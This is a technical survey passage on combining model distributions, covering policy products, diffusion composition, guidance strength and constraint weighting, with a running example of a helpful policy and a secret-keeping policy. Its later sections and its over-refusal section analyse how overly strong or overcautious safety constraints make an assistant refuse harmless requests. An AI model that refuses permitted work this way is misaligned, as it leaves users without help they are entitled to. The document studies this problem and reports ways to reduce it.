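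This amounts to multiplying the first model's probabilities by 1 for tokens on the shared list and by 0 for the rest. The sum of the probabilities that survive, Z_t, measures the overlap at step t, and the cost of restricting the choice is exactly

KL(restricted policy ‖ original policy) = −log Z_t.

The penalty is 0.69 if the shared list keeps half of the original probability, and 4.6 if it keeps 1 percent. PICO sets a minimum for the overlap, Z_t, and lengthens the teacher's list until Z_t reaches it. If no permitted length is enough, the first model chooses that token on its own.

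PICO found a correct answer for up to 80 percent of the groups in which every ordinary attempt had failed. Training with these answers raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on six tests from 27.9 percent with GRPO to 32.0 percent, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 31.8 to 35.4 percent. Overlap mattered as well as correctness. On the four mathematics tests, the smaller model averaged 32.7 percent with GRPO, 33.8 percent with the teacher's own answers and 37.2 percent with the jointly produced answers.

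Letting one model choose alone is harmless in mathematics, because a program checks the final answer before training uses it. But the same rule could leak a secret. A helpful policy and a non-disclosure policy differ most at the word that would reveal the date, and letting the helpful policy choose that word would cause the leak. At that point, the system should either stop or let the non-disclosure policy choose.

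OpenAI's safe-completion training starts by having models imitate example answers. This may help avoid a lack of successes, because it makes safe, helpful answers common enough for the reward to reinforce.

### Early results from robotics

Robotics researchers faced this problem before language models made it prominent. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained separate robot policies and multiplied them. Each policy chose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q estimates the future reward from an action plus a bonus for varying the actions chosen, and α sets the size of that bonus. Averaging two Qs therefore raises each policy to the power ½ and multiplies the results.

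For a single decision, this gives the optimal policy for the average of the two rewards, by the identity for KL-trained policies. Over many decisions, the average of the Qs is too optimistic, because each one assumes that the robot will go on to follow that Q's own policy. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the loss from combining the policies has a limit that depends on their Rényi divergence of order ½,

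D = −2 log ∫ √(π1(a) π2(a)) da,

added up over future states. D is zero for identical policies. It is 1 for the bell curves centered at −1 and 1, and 16 for those at −4 and 4. For two different deterministic policies, which always take one fixed action in each state, it is infinite. More random policies usually overlap more, so the theory favors them for multiplication. Haarnoja and colleagues consider the limit quite loose.

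One test of the method used a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder. One policy learned to push it to a vertical line and another to a horizontal line, and the combined policy had to push it to where the lines crossed. Across three such points, the combined policies missed by an average of 0.09 to 0.15 units, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined task. In one case, the combined policy reached the crossing even though one of its two component policies never pushed the cylinder near it. Deterministic policies trained with another algorithm, DDPG, also combined well, with errors of 0.09 to 0.19, although the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover them. A large divergence therefore suggests that a product may fail but doesn't prove that it will.

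Researchers combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle on a real robot arm. In ten trials each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, while the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked them in three. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. Training had also rewarded the avoidance policy for moving toward the target block, which probably gave the two policies more actions in common.

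Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, designed tasks on which this method fails. One place gave a reward of 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, another gave 0 and 1, and a third gave 0.75 for both. With equal weights, the third place is best, averaging 0.75 against 0.5 for the others. But neither policy favors it, much as neither trained policy in the launch-date example favors C. In a grid of 64 squares, the two places with a reward of 1 were in the same corner and the shared one was in the opposite corner. Both policies moved toward the first corner and differed only once they reached it, so their product went there too.

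Hunt and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a learned term for future disagreement:

Q = b·Q1 + (1 − b)·Q2 − C,

where b is the weight on the first task and C depends on the state and the action. With an exact C, the result is the optimal policy for the combined reward.

The same correction applies to language models, where an action is the next token. With α = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, exp(−C) is the overlap that remains among all possible continuations. The token-level product ignores this overlap. Sequential Monte Carlo accounts for it only after sampling the next token, whereas a learned C would do so beforehand. In the earlier example about when advertising should start, the model would then begin with "At" 93 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

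Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate C and tested it on a moving point, an arm with five joints, a jumping ball and a simulated four-legged "ant". In all four, the corrected policy reached the shared place much more reliably than the plain product, and on the ant only the corrected policy reached it almost every time. However, the correction has to be learned for each pair of policies, and it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two.

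Their method also benefited from a shared store of experience, which separate developers might not have. All the policies learned from it, so each Q was trained on data from places that only the other policy visited.

### When the models have learned too little about the target

In the experiments by Soiffer and colleagues, the main problem is estimates from regions where the models saw little data. They divide the error of a combined diffusion model into two parts. Sampling error is the difference between the outputs and the true product of the learned models. Estimation error is the difference between that product and the product of the real distributions. The total error is at most the sum of the two. A better sampler can reduce only the sampling error. A small overlap increases the estimation error because the product then depends on regions with little data.

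Their simplest test uses two-dimensional bell curves. One source has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other has the reverse. The background model has equal variance in both directions, and changing that variance changes the target:

- With a background variance of 10, the target has a variance of 1 in both directions. All the training distributions cover it well.
- With a background variance of 1, the target has a variance of 10 in both directions, so many of its points are rare in training.

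In both cases, each source differs from the background in only one direction. The sources are therefore factorized conditionals, and a standard sampler would be correct if the gradients were exact. Background variances of 20 and 1.1 give similar targets, but the sources are then no longer factorized conditionals.

About 12 percent of the rare target's points lie more than 3 units from the center in both directions. About one in 1,100 points from each source falls in that region, compared with about one in 140,000 from the background. A sample of 10,000 background points would probably contain none there.

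Soiffer and colleagues trained one diffusion model on all three distributions and combined them with the reweighting method of Skreta and colleagues, using 1 to 256 candidates. With one candidate, this is the same as the standard sampler. The table gives how far the outputs must move to match the true target (the sliced Wasserstein distance), averaged over 30 runs with 10,000 training samples.

| Target and sources | Learned, 1 candidate | Learned, 256 candidates | Exact, 1 candidate | Exact, 256 candidates |
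|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common target, factorized | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Common target, not factorized | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Rare target, factorized | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rare target, not factorized | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With exact gradients, using more candidates either helped or made almost no difference. With learned gradients and a rare target, it made the results several times worse. Soiffer and colleagues explain this for the factorized case by proving that there is no sampling error to correct, so every candidate keeps the same weight when the gradients are exact. When the gradients are learned, any differences in weight come entirely from the models' errors, and copying the candidates with the highest weights amplifies those errors.

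For the rare, factorized target with 256 candidates, increasing the training samples from 100 to 10,000 reduced the distance only from 3.51 to 2.82.

Training a separate model for each distribution usually gave worse results, even though these models learned their own distributions about as well as the shared model did. With separate models, the distance for the same target and 10,000 samples rose from 0.76 with one candidate to 4.74 with 256. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that sharing one network's parameters keeps the learned gradients more consistent with one another. This counts against learning constraints separately, but separate models did better on a rare target built from mixtures of several bell curves. There, 256 candidates reduced the distance to 1.36 with separate models and only to 2.67 with the shared one.

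The mixtures also show that reweighting more candidates can reduce the distance at first and then increase it. With the shared model, the distance fell from 3.96 with one candidate to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256.

### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

Soiffer and colleagues repeated the comparison with pictures of rooms. They asked for either a couch and a painting, which are close to factorized, or a couch and a coffee table, which are not. When the target was common, pictures with both objects made up a quarter of the background's training data and almost half of each source's. When the target was rare, such pictures made up less than 2 percent of each dataset, and 95 percent of the pictures in the background's data showed empty rooms.

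| Requested objects | Pictures with both are common in training | Pictures with both are rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Couch and painting | Usually correct, and 16 candidates fixed the occasional omission | Sometimes both but often only one, with more warping at 16 candidates |
| Couch and coffee table | Often wrong with one candidate, but 16 candidates produced both | Never both, with severe warping |

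Using more candidates repaired the coffee table, which had plenty of training pictures and failed because of sampling error, but not the painting, which had few training pictures and failed mostly because of estimation error. With separately trained models, couches often dominated the picture, and when the target was rare, using many candidates ruined some pictures completely. These results are sample pictures without success rates, so they show the pattern but not how strong it is.

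Based on these experiments, Soiffer and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that in some realistic settings no sampling method can efficiently produce the target from ordinary diffusion models. They tested models with standard training, and only on products that divide out a background. They expect other ordinary generative models to behave similarly but call for experiments to check. Bradley and colleagues also showed that a target can be rare in training and still be reachable, by combining models of single objects to produce pictures with several.

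Soiffer and colleagues recommend changing the training instead of the sampler, for example by using models that represent objects separately. The equivalent for policies would be to train each one on some answers that the other favors, as Hunt and colleagues did with shared experience.

### Measuring overlap before trusting a product

Z alone is a poor measure for comparing different pairs of policies. Two identical policies that choose evenly among a million answers have a Z of one in a million, although their overlap is perfect. A more useful number is the normalizing constant of the product with an exponent of ½ on each policy,

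B = Σ √(π1(y) π2(y)),

which is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with no shared output. It contains the same information as the Rényi divergence, since D = −2 log B. B is 0.61 for the bell curves centered at −1 and 1, and 0.0003 for those at −4 and 4. For the two trained policies in the launch-date example, it is 0.46.

A developer can estimate B by sampling answers from the first policy and averaging √(π2(y)/π1(y)). This is easy with language models because the probability of any complete text can be calculated. When the overlap is very small, the sample will probably miss the few answers that contribute most to B, so the estimate will usually be too low, which is the safer error.

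Long texts need more care because small differences add up. If the overlap is 0.99 at every token, B is only 0.13 after 200 tokens, even though the policies agree closely throughout. Recording the overlap at each token, as PICO does, distinguishes this gradual decline from a sudden drop at one word. A sudden drop shows where the policies conflict, which may be where a secret would appear.

The developer can also check the product's outputs by computing each one's probability under every source policy and comparing it with the probabilities of that policy's usual answers. With the bell curves at −4 and 4, a typical output of the product is so far from each center that only about one in 16,000 of that source's own samples would be as far away. An output this unusual for every policy depends on the least reliable part of what each has learned.

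None of these measures would have revealed the missing plan in the launch-date example, because B barely changes when C disappears, falling from 0.46 to 0.43. The developer also has to sample answers from the base policy and check each one against both constraints. If none of 300 answers passes, the true pass rate is probably below 1 percent. The developer should then add examples of answers that pass both to the base policy's training before learning and multiplying the constraints.

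## How the strength of each constraint changes the output

Even when the base policy does produce answers that pass both constraints, they may stay too rare, because a plain product only shifts the odds. In the launch-date example, C, the useful plan that works for any date, ends up only 3.3 times as likely as A, the plan that leaks it, even with the base policy divided out. A developer who wants a bigger shift can raise the judges' verdicts to a power and sample from

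π(y) ∝ π0(y) · h(y)^a · s(y)^b,

where h(y) and s(y) are the chances that the judges find answer y helpful and non-disclosing. The exponents a and b are the constraint strengths. With both at 3, the judges' 40-to-1 preference for C over A grows to 64,000 to 1, and C becomes about 5,300 times as likely as A.

| Strength of both constraints | A: plan with the date | B: refusal | C: plan for any date | D: vague filler | Joint satisfaction rate | Chance that two answers differ |
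|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 9% | 57% |
| 1 | 13% | 14% | 43% | 30% | 42% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 78% | 20% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 92% | 8% | 72% | 15% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 75% | 2% |

The joint satisfaction rate can't exceed 76 percent, the rate of C itself. Raising the strength from 3 to 5 adds less than four points and removes most of the remaining variety. In a real system, C would stand for thousands of useful plans, and the exponent would favor some of those plans over others. If two plans are equally likely under the base policy and have 0.76 and 0.70 chances of passing both judges, a strength of 10 makes the first 2.3 times as likely as the second, even though both are acceptable.

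Exponents have this effect only because the verdicts are fractions. Raising a verdict of 0 or 1 to a power would not change it.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators use raised exponents routinely. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, trace the practice to classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021. A classifier estimates the probability p(c | x) that a noisy picture x meets the condition c, and the sampler aims at p(x) p(c | x)^γ. The density gradient of that target is

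∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(c | x).

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for a classifier. As in the conditional formula, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x).

Substituting this into the first expression gives

(1 − γ) ∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(x | c).

The exponent γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditional generation. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. A single network can make both predictions if it is sometimes trained without the condition.

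The combined gradient corresponds to the normalized distribution p(x | c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), which the composition operator produces for one constraint at strength γ. Contrary to a common claim, classifier-free guidance does not sample from this distribution, because raising distributions to powers and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first and then raising them to powers. The same mismatch causes errors in products of image models.

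### Guided samplers overshoot

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, found a case where they could calculate the discrepancy exactly. The unconditional distribution is a bell curve with variance 2, and the conditional one has the same center and variance 1. They compared the powered distribution with the outputs of two standard samplers, one that adds fresh noise at every step and one that is deterministic after the initial noise. The resulting variances are

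- 2/(γ + 1) for the powered distribution;
- (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) for the stochastic sampler;
- 2^(1−γ) for the deterministic sampler.

| Guidance scale γ | Powered distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The table shows two separate losses of variety. At γ = 3, the variance would fall from 1 to 0.5 even with perfect sampling, because the exponent narrows the target distribution. The deterministic sampler then halves it again. A better sampler could recover only the second loss, and the developer would have to lower γ to recover the first.

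Bradley and Nakkiran split each step of the stochastic sampler into two parts. In the limit of very small steps, a guided step at strength γ equals a deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution (the predictor) plus a Langevin step toward a powered distribution (the corrector). Each part contributes half of the gradient. The predictor has strength 1, so the corrector must have strength 2γ − 1 for the two to average γ.

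A developer who sets the guidance scale γ to 3 therefore gets a corrector whose target distribution has strength 5. In the bell-curve example, the powered distribution with strength 2γ − 1 has variance 1/γ, and the stochastic sampler's output has nearly the same variance when γ is high. At γ = 10, its variance is 0.105 instead of 0.1.

Bradley and Nakkiran built the two-part sampler for the image generator SDXL, and its images looked similar to those from ordinary guidance at the matching strength. Setting the corrector to the intended γ and running it for several steps at each noise level should bring the samples closer to the powered distribution, but this requires more computation.

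### Samples at the edge of a class

The gap between sampler and target is clearest when the target stays the same as γ changes. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) consider two classes that occupy separate intervals on a line. Because p(c | x) is 1 in the requested class's interval and 0 in the other, the powered distribution is the same for every γ. Yet they prove that as γ grows, a deterministic guided sampler puts almost all its samples near the edge of the requested class's interval that is furthest from the other class.

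A large γ makes the sample swing past the edge of the data before returning. This happens because of noise. The class of a clean picture is certain, but at high noise levels the two classes blur together, and the guidance pushes the sample away from the class it should avoid. A large γ magnifies that push enough to cause the overshoot.

When classes overlap, the powered distribution moves, but much less than the samples do. Suppose the classes are bell curves with variance 1 centered on 1 and −1, and a developer requests the first class with γ = 10. The peak of the powered distribution moves from 1 to about 1.6. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation shows that half of its samples land beyond 3.5, where the powered distribution has less than 2 percent of its probability.

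These results assume perfect models. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that for any error in the learned gradients, however small, there are cases in which a large enough γ sends nearly all the samples outside the data. The swing past the edge takes the sample through regions with almost no training examples, where errors barely affect the training loss but can keep the sample from coming back. This explains why image generators produce distorted pictures when the guidance scale is too high. As a rule of thumb, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest strength at which samples don't swing out and return, which they tested on synthetic data and image datasets.

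Zhao and Schwing reached a similar conclusion from experiments. In their one-dimensional tests, guidance steered samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, where it is uncertain which class a point belongs to, so the results depended heavily on the classifier's quality. With a poor classifier and no extra strength, a noticeable share of the samples requested from one class ended up in the other. Raising the exponent on a poor classifier gives more weight to its mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

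### Collapse toward a typical picture

High guidance also makes pictures resemble one another. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) derives an exact formula for this effect in a simplified model. In this model, the conditional distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, which might represent dogs facing left and dogs facing right. The unconditional distribution is a single bell curve whose mean is equally far from the center of each curve in the mixture. Pfrommer and colleagues made the unconditional distribution cruder because real unconditional models produce much worse pictures than conditional ones.

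In this model, guidance at strength γ moves samples exactly as an unguided sampler would for a stretched mixture, whose centers are γ times as far from the unconditional mean. But the sampler for the stretched mixture should start from noise of variance γ, and the guided sampler starts from variance 1, so its starting points are too close to zero. As a result, its outputs cluster around the image it would produce from zero noise, while the stretching exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested class.

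The crowding has a limit. The guided density equals the stretched mixture multiplied by a factor proportional to

exp(−((γ − 1)/2γ) · ‖z‖²),

where z is the starting noise that would lead to a given picture, in the stretched mixture's coordinates. However large γ becomes, the coefficient never exceeds ½, so some variety survives.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the prediction on several image generators. For FLUX-Klein-9B, they chose prompts that, without guidance, produced an almost even split between two types of picture, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated pictures from the same 512 noise samples at each guidance scale γ and used a vision-language model to sort them. As γ rose, the type that appeared in the almost noise-free picture became more common, but the other type did not vanish. Starting from exactly zero noise gave badly distorted pictures, so the researchers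 removed only the coarse patterns from the noise, which makes this an approximate test.

Some of this would happen even with a perfect sampler. In the same model, the powered distribution's centers are also γ times as far out, so the target itself is exaggerated. The powered distribution also gives each well-separated type a weight proportional to its original share raised to the power γ. At γ = 12, a 55–45 split would become roughly 92–8. Only an exactly even split would stay the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse in the FLUX experiment came from the sampler.

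The model is also limited because it assumes that every bell curve, including the unconditional one, has the same shape. Pfrommer and colleagues expect that the model may stop applying if unconditional generators improve.

### Garish colors and a repair

The most familiar sign of excessive guidance is oversaturated color. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) links it to the compressed representation in which Stable Diffusion works, where each picture is a vector, or list of numbers. Guidance starts from the unconditional prediction of the clean picture and moves toward the conditional prediction and past it, which tends to increase the vector's magnitude. When the researchers raised the guidance scale in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the magnitudes grew, and vectors with larger magnitudes decoded to more saturated pictures.

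Their fix rotates the prediction instead of extending it. It measures the angle between the unconditional and conditional predictions, multiplies it by γ − 1, and turns the conditional prediction further by that amount, up to 60 degrees. The result is at most √2 times as long as the conditional prediction. Jin and colleagues compared the methods on captions from the COCO dataset, using ten network evaluations per picture. The table gives average ratings from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences.

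| Guidance scale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.59 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Most of rotation's advantage at high scales comes from ordinary guidance getting worse. Ordinary guidance rates 0.84 at its best scale, and rotation improves on that by 0.13. An earlier fix called APG did almost as well as rotation, with a best rating of 0.97. Rotation's advantage over ordinary guidance was also smaller in a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 25 evaluations per picture, where rotation rated 0.47 and ordinary guidance 0.40 at a scale of 8. Removing the 60-degree limit cut rotation's rating at that scale from 0.97 to −0.78 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

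Jin and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic. Their measurements show that it makes better pictures, but not that it samples the powered distribution accurately. They also explain why more certainty is not always desirable. If two classes are centered on 1 and −1, a classifier would be almost completely sure that a point at 1,000 belongs to the first class, even though the point resembles neither.

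Raising the strength can also have too little effect. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that classifiers often assign the class a probability near 1 while the picture is still unfinished. For two classes, the gradient of log p(c | x) is 1 − p(c | x) times the gradient of the log-odds. If p(c | x) is 99.99 percent, then even with γ = 10 the guidance is only a thousandth of the log-odds gradient, and the rest of the picture forms with almost no guidance. Javid and colleagues added a term that penalizes high confidence too early, and separately fine-tuned the classifier to be less overconfident. The fine-tuning improved a standard measure of realism by about 3 percent.

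Other artifacts come from specifying the wrong target. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of requesting an object that is red or yellow. Combining the two conditions with constant weights blended them into orange, and stronger guidance reduced variety further. A more accurate sampler would not help, because adding both gradients expresses "red and yellow" instead of "red or yellow".

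### Two constraints with unequal strengths

With two constraints, the output depends on their relative strength as well as their total strength. *Ensemble-Conditioned Molecular Design* (2026) defines each condition's strength as γ·αk, where γ is the overall strength and the αk are shares that add up to one. An unwanted condition gets a negative share.

In the launch-date example, making either constraint too strong produces that constraint's characteristic failure.

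| Helpfulness strength | Non-disclosure strength | A: plan with the date | B: refusal | C: plan for any date | D: vague filler | Joint satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13% | 14% | 43% | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 28% | 0.1% | 66% | 7% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 18% | 50% | 32% | 48% |
| 1 | 30 | 0% | 48% | 45% | 7% | 38% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 8% |

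Between any two answers, each constraint's influence is its strength times the logarithm of the ratio between its verdicts on them. The helpfulness judge rates the leak only slightly above C, 0.95 to 0.80, but the leak overtakes C when the helpfulness constraint's strength is above about 8. The non-disclosure judge rates both a refusal and C as almost certainly safe, at 0.99 and 0.95, but that four-point difference is enough to make the system refuse once the non-disclosure constraint's strength passes 28.

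An overcautious judge causes this at a much lower strength. Suppose it gives C a 0.60 chance of being non-disclosing, perhaps because the plan mentions a launch. With helpfulness at 1, raising the non-disclosure strength from 1 to 5 reduces C's share from 32 percent to 10 percent. Refusals and filler make up almost all the rest.

Tuning each strength separately can mislead the developer. With non-disclosure alone at strength 1, the assistant leaks in 3 percent of answers, which might seem acceptable. Adding helpfulness at strength 1 raises the leak rate to 13 percent, and adding it at strength 3 raises the rate to 28 percent.

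The strengths, which are exponents in the product, can be tuned separately if each constraint changes a different part of the output, as with factorized conditionals. If constraints change the same feature, their strengths interact. Suppose the background is a bell curve centered on 0, and two constraints shift it to −1 and 1 without changing its width. At strengths a and b, the product is centered on b − a. Equal strengths cancel out and leave the center at 0, as if neither constraint had been applied. Strengths of 1 and 3 move it to 2, twice as far as the second constraint moves it alone at strength 1.

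Kieu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Modaliff*, use a separate weight for each condition in a model that generates text, images and audio. Their formula assumes the conditions are independent given the noisy output, and they acknowledge that it captures interactions between conditions poorly. As an alternative, they fine-tune the model on captions that describe both inputs together.

The right strength also depends on how the model learned each condition. *MuseControlLite* (2025) used separate guidance scales for musical attributes and reference audio because its music generator often followed the added conditions too closely after fine-tuning. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) trained a network to choose the guidance scale, and the chosen scale varied with the class of picture and the stage of sampling. A single guidance scale is therefore unlikely to suit every request, even for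 one constraint.

### Stronger guidance for text

Language models that write one token at a time avoid the errors that noise introduces into guidance, but raising the exponents still sharpens their target distribution. Some newer language models use diffusion instead. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, and developers guide it much as they guide image generators. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026), which studies text models based on continuous diffusion, also reports that stronger guidance improves quality but reduces variety.

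In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) measured whether guidance helps LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, follow instructions such as including certain words. They used 13 tasks with 200 prompts each and a guidance strength equivalent to γ = 3. In every task, the model succeeded on some prompts without guidance and failed on others either way, while guidance helped on some and hurt on others. An average success rate would hide these differences. Moderate guidance could make the text more fluent, but stronger guidance could make it less fluent.

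Their analysis explains how guidance can backfire. For a small extra strength w, the change in the probability of eventual success from one step is approximately

w · Cov(δ, q),

where δ is how much guidance favors each possible next state of the text and q is the chance of success from that state. If guidance favors continuations that look typical of the request but lead to failure, the covariance is negative and more strength makes things worse.

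When guidance helped, it often did so early. Zhou and colleagues turned guidance off before the end for prompts where they could find a suitable point, and let the model finish alone. Success was not meaningfully worse than with guidance throughout on any of the 13 tasks, although many tokens were still blank when guidance stopped. Stopping early would be riskier for non-disclosure, because a model can reveal a secret in any token it has yet to write.

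### Over-refusal

Evidence that stronger safety constraints cause refusals comes mostly from methods other than multiplication. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested the effect of strength more directly by adding a vector associated with refusal to a model's internal activations and varying its size. They built 11 such vectors from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of requests with missing information.

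The test set had equal numbers of prompts that the model should refuse and prompts that it should answer, and without the vector the model refused half of each. As the strength increased, both refusal rates rose together toward 100 percent, so the model got no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The vectors differed considerably, but they gave nearly the same trade-off and mainly changed the wording of the refusals.

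*OPIUM* (2026) reports what one such vector cost Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and what a repair recovered.

| | Complied with harmful requests | Complied fully with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| With refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| With *OPIUM*'s repair | 27.5% | 61.3% |

With the repair, the model answered more harmless requests than it did without the vector, but harmful compliance fell by only 5 points, compared with 18 for the vector alone. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the repair raised full compliance with harmless requests by only 2 points over the vector alone.

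In the launch-date example, the blanket refusals come from the target distribution itself. The percentages were calculated exactly, without sampling, so a better sampler would reproduce the refusals more faithfully. In a real language model, a developer can check whether the target or the sampler is responsible by comparing the weight π0(y) h(y)^a s(y)^b of a good answer with that of the refusal the system gave. If similar good answers together outweigh the refusals but rarely appear, the sampler is at fault. If the refusals have more weight, the developer has to change the constraint strengths or the judge.

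One such change is to stop rewarding certainty above a cutoff. Suppose the developer gives a factor of 1 to any answer with at least a 0.9 chance of being non-disclosing. B, C and D then all have a factor of 1, so raising the non-disclosure strength suppresses the leak without favoring the refusal. With a helpfulness strength of 3 and any large non-disclosure strength, the assistant gives C 90 percent of the time and refuses about once in a thousand answers. However, the cutoff has to suit the judge. If the judge gave C only 0.60, a high non-disclosure strength would suppress C along with the leak.
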